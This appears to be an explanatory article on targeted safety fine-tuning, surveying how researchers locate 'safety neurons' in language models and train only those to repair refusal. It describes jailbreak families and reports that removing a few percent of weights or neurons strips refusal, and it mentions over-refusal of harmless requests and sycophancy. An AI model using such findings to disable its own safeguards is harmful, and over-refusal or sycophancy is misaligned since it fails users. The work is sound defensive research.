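# Using Interpretability Findings to Target Safety Fine-Tuning in Language Models

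## What targeted safety fine-tuning is

Targeted safety fine-tuning repairs a language model that complies with harmful requests it should refuse. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small, specialised set of examples. Researchers look inside the model to find which parts are involved in refusal and which prompts make refusal fail. They then use those findings to choose which examples to train on and which of the model's weights to train. Weights, or parameters, are the billions of adjustable numbers that determine what the model writes.

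A developer might train a chat model to refuse requests for help with fraud, only for someone to find that it fully answers the same request when it is placed inside a story or written in another language. Prompts written to make a safety-trained model comply with a harmful request are called jailbreaks. The developer can put a filter around the model, which leaves the weakness inside it, or retrain the model, which requires deciding what to change. In *NeuroBreak*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that better training data cannot fully solve the problem of jailbreaks, because new attacks keep exposing weaknesses even in extensively fine-tuned models. They argue that developers also need to know what goes wrong inside the model.

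The repair runs as a loop:

1. Attack the model and record the failure prompts, the ones on which it behaves unsafely.
2. Look for the causes inside the model, usually by scoring its components for how much they matter to refusal.
3. Choose weights or examples on the strength of those scores, and train.
4. Retest, on attacks and on ordinary tasks, and go round again if failures remain.

Targeted safety fine-tuning takes two forms. In the first, developers train a small set of the model's components, such as chosen neurons, and leave the rest unchanged. In the second, they use evidence from inside the model to choose the training examples. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics example of the second form, in which researchers estimated how much each training demonstration helped or hurt and matched the best known results with 33% of the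 original data. Developers can also use both forms at once.

Most of the evidence comes from academic experiments on open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The methods require access to a model's internals, so outside researchers cannot try them on commercial models that they can use only through an interface.

### Inside a transformer layer

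The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of $d$ numbers called the hidden state. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, write the step from layer $l$ to the next as

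$$h^{l+1} = h^l + \mathrm{MHA}(h^l) + \mathrm{MLP}(h^l + \mathrm{MHA}(h^l)).$$

Multi-head attention (MHA) brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward network (FFN), also called the MLP, works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

In most of the models that matter here, the feed-forward network has a gated form:

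$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\sigma(xW_{gate}) \odot xW_{up}\big)\,W_{down}.$$

The matrices $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$ each map the hidden state $x$ to a vector of length $d_{FFN}$, which is usually larger than $d$. The layer applies the nonlinear function $\sigma$ to the first vector, multiplies the result by the second entry by entry (written $\odot$), and uses $W_{down}$ to bring the product back to length $d$. Shazeer introduced this family of layers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted one version of it.

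The formula is easier to use as a sum. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th columns of $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$, and let $v_i$ be the $i$-th row of $W_{down}$. Then

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d_{FFN}} m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot u_i).$$

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, derived this reading for the older, ungated layer and called the $v_i$ value vectors. Training fixes the value vectors, while the coefficients $m_i$ change with every input. Each $v_i$ raises the scores of some tokens in the final prediction and lowers others, so one can list the tokens whose scores it raises most. In GPT-2, a small early model with about 36,000 value vectors, annotators matched 37% of those top tokens to a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors.

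Papers on safety attach the word "neuron" to quite different pieces of this machinery:

- Chen and colleagues mean the number $m_i$, the activation just before $W_{down}$.
- The value vector $v_i$ is the neuron for Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks*. Since $m_i$ scales $v_i$ and nothing else, this picks out the same unit as the activation does, seen from the side of its weights.
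- Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, count any single row or column of any weight matrix, attention included. NeuroBreak's definition is close to this.
- For Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, a neuron is the set of weights that produces one output number of a matrix. In $W_{gate}$ that is $g_i$. In $W_{down}$ it cuts across all the value vectors.
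- In *NeST* (2026) it is one coordinate of the hidden state.
- Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, use the word for a single weight.

"Neuron" here means a row or column of a weight matrix, or the activation it produces, unless the difference matters. A selector is a method for scoring neurons by their importance to a kind of task. A safety neuron is one that a selector ranks as important for recognising or refusing harmful requests, and a utility neuron is one that it ranks as important for ordinary language tasks.

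The difference matters most when papers report percentages, because a percentage of neurons and a percentage of weights measure different things. Chen and colleagues' 20,000 safety neurons make up 5.7% of the roughly 350,000 feed-forward neurons in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Wei and colleagues rank individual weights within each row of a matrix, so the 3% of weights they identify are scattered across many rows and may not include any complete row.

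Researchers also read hidden states with probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's activations. A probe typically has the form $P(\text{harmful} \mid h) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state and the weight vector $w$ gives a direction in which the predicted probability of harm increases. An accurate probe shows that information about harmfulness is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it.

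### Training, and ways of limiting it

Developers usually make a model safe in two stages, as Chen and colleagues describe. Supervised fine-tuning comes first and trains the model to reproduce good answers. Preference training follows and moves it towards the answers people prefer when they compare several. Targeted repairs mostly use the supervised kind. The developer pairs each harmful prompt with the refusal that the model should have given, and trains to reduce the loss

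$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid \text{prompt}, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the refusal. The loss is high when the model gives the desired refusal a low probability. Its gradient indicates, for every weight, which way a small change would lower the loss. The sets can be tiny: Zhao and colleagues train on 50 documents, Shi and colleagues on 100 examples per attack.

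Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank-8 correction, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. But the correction can still alter any entry of the matrix, whether or not that entry affects refusal. Neuron-targeted tuning updates only chosen rows or columns of the original matrix.

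Several experiments also compare against the circuit-breaker defence, which trains an added component to interrupt the model when its internal activations begin to lead to harmful output. Because this defence acts on the harmful answer as it forms, it does not need to detect the jailbreak that prompted the answer.

### Attacks and measures

Jailbreaks made by the same method form an attack family, and several families recur in the experiments. GCG uses automatic optimisation to find a string of text to append to the request. AutoDAN automatically rewrites whole prompts. PAIR has a second language model revise the request over several rounds, and TAP extends this by following several lines of revision at once. DeepInception hides the request inside nested fictional scenes, and DAP hides it in an unrelated, distracting task. MultiJail is a set of harmful requests translated from English into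 nine other languages. Shi and colleagues use the Chinese part.

The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that get an unsafe answer, and the safe rate is the share that get a safe one. The two add up to 100% if the same judge counts every answer as either safe or unsafe, but papers use different judges. Wei and colleagues count an attack as successful when the answer contains none of the usual phrases of refusal. Shi and colleagues began with a similar keyword test but dropped it because some answers opened with an apology and then supplied the harmful material. They switched to a trained classifier, which agreed with two human evaluators on 96.0% and 96.5% of 200 sampled answers.

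A safe rate can be misleading even when the classifier is good. On MultiJail, Shi and colleagues accept only answers in Chinese, and the unrepaired 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 replied almost entirely in English. Its safe rate of 0% therefore does not mean that it answered every request harmfully.

A model that refuses everything would have a perfect safe rate, so careful researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Shi and colleagues test 100 harmless queries and count refusals by keyword. This method works better on harmless queries than on harmful ones because a model has little reason to apologise before answering a harmless query.

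### Where the idea came from

The idea of changing a model's behaviour by finding and editing a few neurons began with work on facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an earlier model that fills in blanks, and found about four neurons for each fact, such as the capital of Ireland. Setting these neurons' activations to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for being highly active made almost no difference. The team then altered the weights attached to the neurons for each fact, as a first attempt at updating facts without training. Geva and colleagues soon tried a similar approach on behaviour, and reduced the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half by strengthening ten weighted value vectors.

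Work on refusal followed in 2024. Wei and colleagues looked for the smallest part of Llama 2's chat models whose removal would eliminate safety behavior but preserve other abilities. Removing about 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, with little loss on ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues instead copied activations from a safety-trained model into a version without that training. Copying the activations of about 5% of the feed-forward neurons recovered 90% of the safety, while copying those of the same number of random neurons per layer had no effect. Zhao and colleagues estimated that safety depends on less than 1% of parameters. Switching off roughly 0.5% of neurons in Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model raised average attack success from 4.2% to 87.2%, while switching off an equal number of random neurons raised it only to 6.0%. *Targeted Interpretable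 Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between selected and random neurons in models that also process images.

These results all indicate that refusal depends on a small part of the model, but they are much less consistent about which part. Zhao and colleagues found 77% of that Llama 2 model's safety neurons in attention, where Chen and colleagues had not looked. Eswar and colleagues list competing accounts in which refusal depends on one direction in the hidden state, several independent directions, or a single neuron.

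Removing or transplanting activations shows what refusal relies on. Developers who use this evidence to target fine-tuning must also assume that the neurons refusal relies on are the best ones to train. Zhao and colleagues made this assumption when they tuned only the neurons they had found.

### Why target at all

One hope is that targeting will make safety fine-tuning cheaper. Orgad and colleagues note that retraining a flawed model is expensive and may introduce new faults. They count "surgical" repairs among the most useful things interpretability could offer, but say these are not yet fully practical. Zhao and colleagues report training times of two to four minutes for their method on three chat models, compared with 23 to 43 minutes for circuit breakers. Some of that difference surely comes from making only one pass through 50 documents, which would be quick no matter which weights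 were updated.

Developers also hope to do less damage to other abilities. Wei and colleagues explain that damage is likely because refusing a harmful request relies mostly on general language skill. To refuse to give the steps of a fraud, for example, a model must understand the request, recognize that it involves something illegal, and compose a suitable reply. Chen and colleagues found that the neurons important for safety overlap considerably with those important for helpfulness, but that the two require different activations of the shared neurons. Training that avoids these neurons, or at least freezes most of the model, should do less damage.

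The last advantage is that people can inspect the edit. Shi and colleagues change between 113 and 1,024 neurons, depending on the model and the training budget, and a developer can list these neurons, compare them before and after fine-tuning, and switch them off to see what happens. Interpreting the neurons is harder. When Chen and colleagues used the vocabulary method of Geva and colleagues to find the tokens that their top safety neurons promote most, none were related to safety.

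## How safety neurons are found

Some methods for finding safety neurons need only harmful prompts, while others need prompts paired with answers or a second copy of the model without safety training. They also differ in what they measure. Some estimate how much the model's output would change if a neuron were removed. Others compare the neuron's activity on harmful and harmless text, which takes less compute but gives weaker evidence that refusal depends on the neuron.

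### Switching neurons off

Zhao and colleagues need only a set $X$ of harmful queries, with no answers. Their score for a neuron $N$ in layer $l$ on a query $x$ is the distance between the layer's output with and without that neuron:

$$I(N,x) = \lVert h^{l}_{\setminus N}(x) - h^{l}(x) \rVert_2 .$$

Here $h^l(x)$ is the normal output and $h^{l}_{\setminus N}(x)$ is the output after setting the neuron's weights to zero. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its score reaches a threshold $\varepsilon$ on every query in $X$.

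Removing neurons one at a time would take far too long in a model with hundreds of thousands of them, so the team uses shortcuts. The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum of terms $m_i v_i$, where $m_i$ is neuron $i$'s activation and $v_i$ is its output weight vector. Removing neuron $i$ deletes its term, so the neuron's score is the size of that term, $|m_i|\,\lVert v_i \rVert_2$. A single run of the model gives every $m_i$.

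Attention needs an approximation. An attention layer gives each token a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the first draws on the second. The softmax function turns these products into proportions that add up to 1. Switching off one coordinate of the queries or keys removes one term, $\Delta$, from every dot product. The score is the resulting change in the proportions:

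$$\left\lVert \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}-\Delta}{\sqrt{d}}\right) - \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) \right\rVert_2 .$$

A feed-forward neuron's score is a distance between hidden states, while an attention neuron's score is a change in proportions. This difference in units matters for the dispute over where safety neurons are.

Requiring a high score on every query removes neurons that respond to only one subject, such as explosives, but not neurons that are active on all text. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same procedure on Wikipedia articles, the resulting "foundation neurons" overlapped with the safety neurons. They report that training only the safety neurons outside the overlap did not protect the model completely, because there were too few of them. Yet switching off all the safety neurons in Llama 2 lowered its average score on two benchmarks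 (MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems) only from 36.5 to 34.8, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 35.6. Such a small drop is hard to reconcile with a large overlap, unless two benchmarks are too coarse to show the damage.

### Weight times gradient, minus ordinary text

Wei and colleagues score individual weights, and they need answers as well as prompts. They took 420 harmful instructions and had Llama 2 write its own refusals to them. For each pair they computed the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ and scored each weight by

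$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,\big|\,W_{ij}\cdot \nabla_{W_{ij}}\mathcal{L}(x)\,\big| .$$

The gradient is the change in loss per unit change in the weight. Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-W_{ij}$, so multiplying the gradient by $-W_{ij}$ estimates the resulting change in loss. This first-order estimate is good only for small changes, but one backward pass per example is enough to score every weight in the model. The absolute value discards the sign, so a weight that works against refusal can score as high as one that supports it.

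Used alone, this score picks out weights that the model needs for almost everything. Removing the top-scoring ones destroyed Llama 2's safety but also cut its average accuracy on six language tasks from 0.58 to about 0.35. Wei and colleagues therefore computed a second score on ordinary instructions, after filtering out any that touched on safety. They took the top $q\%$ of weights for safety, $S^s(q)$, and subtracted the top $p\%$ for utility, $S^u(p)$:

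$$S(p,q) = S^s(q) \setminus S^u(p).$$

Suppose a model has 1,000 neurons and $p = q = 1$, so ten neurons rank high for safety and ten for utility. If four are on both lists, removing them from the safety list leaves six safety neurons. The Jaccard index, a common measure of overlap, divides the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one, which here gives $4/16 = 0.25$. If the developer raises $p$ to 5, the utility list grows to 50 neurons and might include three more from the safety list, leaving only three safety neurons. A higher $p$ protects ordinary abilities better but leaves fewer safety neurons.

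Wei and colleagues ran their experiment on individual weights, trying values of $p$ and $q$ from 0.1 to 90. The best settings were around 5. With subtraction, they could break Llama 2's safety by removing 3% of its weights and still keep accuracy above 0.5.

Subtraction suits that experiment, which aimed to break safety without damaging anything else. It is less clearly suited to repairing safety, because a neuron that serves both refusal and ordinary language may be the one whose behaviour has to change, and subtraction excludes it.

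### Integrated gradients for open-ended answers

The early work on factual knowledge could score a neuron by its effect on the probability of one correct word, such as "Dublin". A jailbreak prompt has no single correct response, because the model can refuse or comply in many ways, so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of what a neuron does.

Shi and colleagues get round this by using the model's own answer as the reference. They first let the model answer the attack prompt, choosing the most probable token each time, and store its probabilities for every possible token at each of the $T$ positions. Call these $Y_{nat}$. Then they reduce one neuron's activation from its normal value $v$ to $\alpha v$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and run the model again over the same answer so that the positions line up. The similarity between the two runs is the negative of their average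 cross-entropy (CE), a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another:

$$\mathrm{Sim}(\alpha v) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{CE}\big(Y(\alpha v)^{(t)},\, Y_{nat}^{(t)}\big).$$

The neuron's score adds up the gradient of this similarity as the activation rises from zero to normal:

$$I = v\int_0^1 -\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{Sim}(\alpha v)}{\partial v}\, d\alpha .$$

Up to its sign, the integral equals the total change in similarity from switching the neuron off. The team approximates it with ten steps. A single gradient at the normal activation would not work, because the two runs are identical there, so similarity is at its maximum and the gradient is zero for every neuron, important or not.

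For each attack prompt, Shi and colleagues list the 100 highest-scoring neurons in their two smaller models and the 200 highest-scoring in the two Llama models. They then keep the neurons that appear in these lists for more than 5% of the prompts. With 100 prompts, a neuron would need to appear in at least six lists. This rule is far looser than Zhao and colleagues' rule, which requires a high score on every query, so it also includes neurons that matter to only some versions of an attack.

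The score measures a neuron's importance to whatever the model answered, whether that was a refusal or instructions for a crime, so it is not specific to safety. The method also does not subtract neurons needed for ordinary text. Shi and colleagues suspect that on Chinese prompts it picks up neurons for understanding Chinese along with neurons for recognising malice. This would explain why their repaired Llama models began refusing in Chinese instead of replying in English, but they did not test it.

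### Linear probes

*NeST* trains a probe to tell harmful prompts from benign ones and reads the neurons off its weights. The input is a balanced set of both kinds of prompt. For each prompt the researchers record the activations in a layer at every token, and keep each neuron's highest value:

$$\tilde h_{i}(x) = \max_{t} h_{t,i}(x).$$

They use the maximum because the harmful part of a request may be only a word or two, and averaging over the whole prompt would dilute it. In the method's equations, $h$ is the hidden state, but the implementation records the outputs of $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$, so each coordinate corresponds to one column of one of those matrices.

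The probe takes these highest values as its input. A large positive weight $w_i$ means that high activity in neuron $i$ makes the probe more confident that the prompt is harmful. The researchers standardise the weights within each layer and keep the outliers:

$$z_i = \frac{w_i - \mu}{s + \epsilon}, \qquad S = \{\, i : z_i > z_{thr} \text{ and } w_i > 0 \,\},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's probe weights and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the weights followed a bell curve, a threshold of 3 would keep about one neuron in 740.

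Probing is quick because it takes one forward pass per prompt and a simple classifier. But a probe's weights are an imperfect measure of a neuron's importance. When two neurons carry the same information, the probe can split the weight between them or give it all to one. A neuron whose activity varies little also needs a larger weight to have the same influence on the prediction, and standardising the weights across a layer does not correct for that.

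### Comparing activations directly

It is also possible to skip the classifier and just subtract. Chen and colleagues did this in 2024 with two versions of the same model, $M_1$ before safety training and $M_2$ after it. They let $M_1$ answer a prompt, ran both models over the resulting text, and took the root mean square difference in each neuron's activation over the tokens of the answer:

$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{tokens } j}\big(a_i(M_1)[j] - a_i(M_2)[j]\big)^2},$$

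where $n$ is the total number of answer tokens across all prompts. The neurons with the highest scores are those whose activity safety training changed most.

The comparison makes sense only if a given neuron has the same function in both models. To ensure this, the team used a form of training that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns only how much to scale activations. Commercial developers generally change the original weights, and Chen and colleagues say they do not know how that would affect the result. The method also requires the model from before safety training, which outsiders often don't have.

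Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, compare prompts instead of models. Their method, contrastive neuron attribution, records the activation just before $W_{down}$ at the last token of each prompt. It then takes the difference between the averages for harmful prompts $P^+$ and benign prompts $P^-$:

$$\delta_i = \frac{1}{|P^+|}\sum_{x \in P^+} a_i(x) - \frac{1}{|P^-|}\sum_{x \in P^-} a_i(x).$$

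Across the whole model, the method keeps the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons with the largest absolute difference. To remove neurons that are highly active on most prompts, it runs a varied set of prompts and discards any neuron that ranks among the most active 0.1% on at least 80% of them.

Setting the selected activations to zero cut refusals by more than half in six of eight chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts fell from 87% to 2%. Scores on MMLU stayed within a point of the original. The refusal counts somewhat overstate the method's effect because they come from matching keywords. When a second language model graded how harmful the answers were, the average score rose by 31% for the Qwen models but only 6% for the Llama models, so many of the Llama answers had lost their refusal phrases without becoming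 much more dangerous.

### What these comparisons can mistake for harmfulness

A probe can use any difference between its two sets of prompts to separate them. *NeST* draws the harmful prompts from three collections of harmful questions and the benign ones from Natural Reasoning, a collection of reasoning problems, so the two sets differ in much more than harm. A probe could do well by detecting scientific vocabulary or the way an exam question sets out its premises. It might also use length, since the highest activation over a long prompt tends to exceed the highest over a short one. Some of the selected neurons may therefore respond to a topic or a style of question and have little to do with harm.

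A probe's high accuracy does not show that the part of the model it reads is specialized for refusal. Wei and colleagues trained a probe on each of Llama 2's 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention layers, and more than half of the probes were over 95% accurate at telling harmful instructions from harmless ones. That many heads cannot all be specialized for refusal. Removing the heads with the most accurate probes also reduced safety less than removing the weights found by subtraction, when both left the model with the same accuracy on ordinary tasks.

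Better-matched prompts help. Herring and colleagues' short list pairs "Explain how to hotwire a car" with "Explain how to change a tire", and a question about hacking into an email account with one about opening a new account. The topic and phrasing stay almost the same while the intention changes. Other pairs match less closely. Picking a lock is paired with baking a cake, so a neuron that responds to locks could be mistaken for a safety neuron. A stricter set would also include harmless questions in alarming language, such as how to kill a frozen computer program.

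A neuron can distinguish harmful requests without causing refusal. Herring and colleagues applied their selector to base models, which have had no training as assistants, and found neurons with comparable differences in activity. Silencing or amplifying these neurons changed the content of the text but did not make the models refuse. Silencing could not have lowered refusal much in six of the eight base models, because they refused fewer than 15% of harmful prompts to begin with. The amplification results are stronger evidence, but the published examples cover only two base models and one question, about picking a lock.

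### Why one neuron can serve several functions

All these selectors treat a neuron as something that either belongs to safety or does not. Many neurons do not divide up that way. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, start from the superposition hypothesis, according to which a language model represents more concepts than it has dimensions to put them in. They write a hidden state as

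$$h = Ws + \xi,$$

where $s$ lists how strongly each of $N$ concepts is present, the columns of $W$ are the concepts' directions, $\xi$ is noise, and $N$ is larger than the number of dimensions $d$.

For example, three concepts in two dimensions are best represented by directions 120 degrees apart, such as $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The first coordinate changes with all three concepts and the second with two of them. The representation still works when few concepts are present at once, because the interference between them is then small. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts in this way is called polysemantic.

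Closely related behaviours, such as safety and helpfulness, can also share neurons. Chen and colleagues took the roughly 15,000 neurons that ranked high for both and copied their activations from a helpfulness-trained model into a safety-trained one, which became more helpful and less safe. Copying in the other direction made the helpfulness-trained model safer and less helpful. Refusal here depends on how active the shared neurons are, so it is misleading to call them refusal neurons with a secondary function.

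Wang and colleagues' answer is to stop selecting neurons and select features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger learned list, and many of those features correspond to a single recognisable concept. The researchers run the model on safe and unsafe responses and compute, for each feature $i$, the difference in its average activation:

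$$\Delta_i = \big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[a_i] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}[a_i]\,\big| .$$

They keep the features with the largest differences. Each feature has a decoder direction, the vector that the autoencoder adds to its reconstruction of the hidden state when the feature is active. The researchers condense these vectors into a smaller set of perpendicular directions that preserves most of their variation (80% in the main experiments). Each of the resulting directions can involve every neuron in a layer. The researchers use these directions as the starting point for a LoRA correction.

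The paper includes a proof that this recovers safety-related directions better than working with raw hidden states. If safety involves $r$ directions, the difference between the average safe and average unsafe hidden states is a single vector, so it captures only one of them, while selecting $r$ separate features can capture them all. However, one averaged vector is a weak baseline, since other methods could extract several directions from the raw states. The proof also assumes that features unrelated to safety have the same average activation on both sets of responses. This assumption fails if the sets differ in topic or style, and the autoencoder method can then select features that track those differences instead of safety, as a probe can.

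### Selecting neurons together

Scoring neurons one at a time has another weakness. If two neurons do the same work, removing either changes little, and both get low scores even though the model cannot do without the pair. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, search for the whole set at once. They attach a switch $m_u$ to every unit $u$ in the search, which can be a weight, a neuron, an attention head or a layer, and train the switches while leaving the model alone. The basic objective is

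$$\min_{m}\; D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{\text{masked}}\big) + \lambda \sum_u m_u .$$

The first term penalises any difference between the answers of the full model and those of the model with some units switched off. The second penalises every unit left on, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Each unit's switch is either 0 (off) or 1 (on) when the model runs. A jump between these values has no useful gradient, so during training the researchers use the gradient of a smooth curve instead.

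With this approach they found a safety circuit made up of 3.03% of attention heads and 0.79% of neurons. Removing it raised attack success from 0.8% to 96.9% while preserving 92.1% of the model's general ability. The optimisation has to run to convergence for each model, whereas Herring and colleagues' method needs only a few forward passes. The circuit it finds also depends on $\lambda$, since a heavier penalty produces a smaller circuit.

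### Where the safety neurons are

The selectors disagree about location, as the table shows.

| Study | Where it searches | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Attention and feed-forward | 77% of safety neurons in attention (Llama 2, 7B); early layers essential |
| Wei and colleagues | Attention and feed-forward | Safety and utility overlap less in feed-forward layers |
| Shi and colleagues | Feed-forward only | Mostly middle layers (Gemma, 2B) |
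| Chen and colleagues | Feed-forward only | At least eight of ten listed top neurons in layers 26 to 30 of 32 (Llama 2, 7B) |
| Herring and colleagues | Feed-forward only | 87% of the top 200 in the last three of 16 layers (Llama 3.2, 1B) |

Part of the conflict comes from where the studies searched. Three of these five studies did not look for attention neurons, and neither did *NeST*, so their results are not evidence against Zhao and colleagues' 77% figure.

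The split between attention and feed-forward neurons also depends on how each kind is measured. Zhao and colleagues apply one threshold to all neurons, but they measure feed-forward neurons by how much a hidden state changes and attention neurons by how much the attention weights change. Rescaling either measure would change how many neurons of that kind pass the threshold. The team explains the split by arguing that recognising a threat depends on understanding, which they attribute to attention, and requires little retrieval of knowledge, which they attribute to feed-forward layers. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after counting the neurons.

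The way a method ranks neurons can also determine where it finds them. Wei and colleagues take the same percentage from every row of every matrix, so their safety weights are initially spread evenly through the model. They then subtract the weights that also matter for utility. This removes more from attention, where the overlap is greater, so the final list favours feed-forward layers. *NeST* standardises its scores within each layer, so they cannot be used to compare the importance of different layers. Herring and colleagues rank raw differences across the whole model, which favours layers with large activations.

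As a check, Herring and colleagues applied their selector to two tasks unrelated to safety, naming capital cities and making verbs agree with their subjects. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, 86.5% of the top neurons for capitals and 82.5% of those for grammar were in the last three layers, close to the 87% for refusal. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the share for refusal was 58%, below the 68.5% for capitals. We can therefore infer little about refusal in particular from the late position of its neurons. Measuring at the last token of the prompt probably contributes to this pattern, because the last layers are then preparing the first word of the answer, whatever the task.

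Zhao and colleagues have firmer evidence for the early layers, because they switched neurons off layer by layer. Switching off the safety neurons in the first ten layers of Llama 2 almost completely destroyed refusal. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, they had to switch off nearly all the safety neurons to get the same effect. But late layers depend on the output of early ones. If early layers detect that a request is harmful and later ones turn that into a refusal, damage to the early layers will prevent refusal even if the final decision happens near the end. Findings that point to early, middle and late layers could therefore all be correct, but about different steps.

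They may also concern different behaviour. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) traces harmful output mainly to late feed-forward layers and less to attention. The components that produce a harmful answer may not be the ones that would have produced a refusal. At its finest level, the study tests blocks of neighbouring neurons, assuming that neurons with related functions sit side by side. There is no strong reason to expect this in a feed-forward layer, because shuffling the neurons doesn't change the output as long as their incoming and outgoing weights move with them.

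The selectors disagree, so a developer's choice between them determines which weights get trained. Zhao and colleagues' selector picks neurons mainly in the attention layers, while Shi and colleagues' picks them only in the feed-forward layers. Both teams nevertheless repaired the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model almost completely on their own sets of attacks, with Zhao and colleagues reporting average attack success of 2% and Shi and colleagues an average safe rate above 99%. Either training can restore refusal through several parts of the model, or the training examples account for much of the improvement wherever the developer applies them.

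## How training is restricted to the chosen neurons

Once a selector has produced a list of neurons, the developer has to train them while keeping the rest of the model unchanged, usually by masking the gradients. Some teams instead train a small correction that applies only to the chosen neurons, or learn how strongly to amplify each one.

### Gradient masking

Ordinary fine-tuning computes a gradient for every weight and then takes a small step to lower the loss. Gradient masking adds one operation in between. For each batch of training examples, the training program does the following:

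1. Run the model on the prompts and the desired refusals, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient for every weight.
3. Set the gradient to zero in every row or column that is not on the list.
4. Take the step.

For a weight matrix $W$ this amounts to

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,(M \odot \nabla_W \mathcal{L}),$$

where the mask $M$ has ones in the selected rows or columns and zeros elsewhere, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose a matrix has three rows with gradients $(0.4, -0.2)$, $(0.1, 0.3)$ and $(-0.5, 0.2)$, and only the second row is on the list. With a learning rate of 0.1, the second row changes by $(-0.01, -0.03)$ and the other two stay as they were.

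Setting a weight's gradient to zero may not freeze it, because many training set-ups also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of its gradient. The developer then has to exempt the unselected weights from the decay. Masking also saves less computation than the small number of trained weights suggests, because the program still has to work backwards through all the later layers to get the gradient for a neuron in an early one.

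The effect of training depends on which of a neuron's weights the developer changes. A feed-forward neuron adds $m_i v_i$ to its layer's output. Changing the value vector $v_i$ alters what the neuron adds when it is active. Changing $g_i$ and $u_i$, the neuron's columns in $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$, alters which inputs activate it. Shi and colleagues train only value vectors, and *NeST* trains only columns of $W_{gate}$ and $W_{up}$. Zhao and colleagues train the rows and columns their selector finds, many of which are in attention weights.

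Training the chosen neurons also changes the activations of frozen neurons in later layers. If training changes $v_i$ by $\delta$, the layer's output changes by $m_i\delta$ on every token for which the neuron is active, whether or not the prompt is harmful. All the later layers receive this altered hidden state. Masking the weight updates therefore doesn't limit how much the model's answers can change.

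Narrower updates tend to cause less damage. In *NeuronTune*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how much of a single layer an older editing method, DINM, could change in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. When DINM could change the whole layer, the model refused every prompt in SafeEdit, a set of harmful questions embedded in jailbreaks, but it also refused 98% of harmless instructions and its MMLU score fell to zero. When DINM could change 20% of the layer, the model still refused 86% of harmless instructions. At 5%, it refused only 4% of them and scored 62% on MMLU, but it refused only 43% of the harmful prompts. Neuron selection is meant to keep the protection while making only a small update.

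The masking procedure can also be applied to behaviors other than refusal. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2025) tunes about 3% of feed-forward neurons to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to tell users what they want to hear.

### SN-Tune: fifty refusals, once each

Zhao and colleagues' method, SN-Tune (safety neuron tuning), combines gradient masking with very little training. The team trains the model for one pass over 50 documents in which a model refuses a harmful request, with an initial learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They chose these settings to change the existing weights as little as possible.

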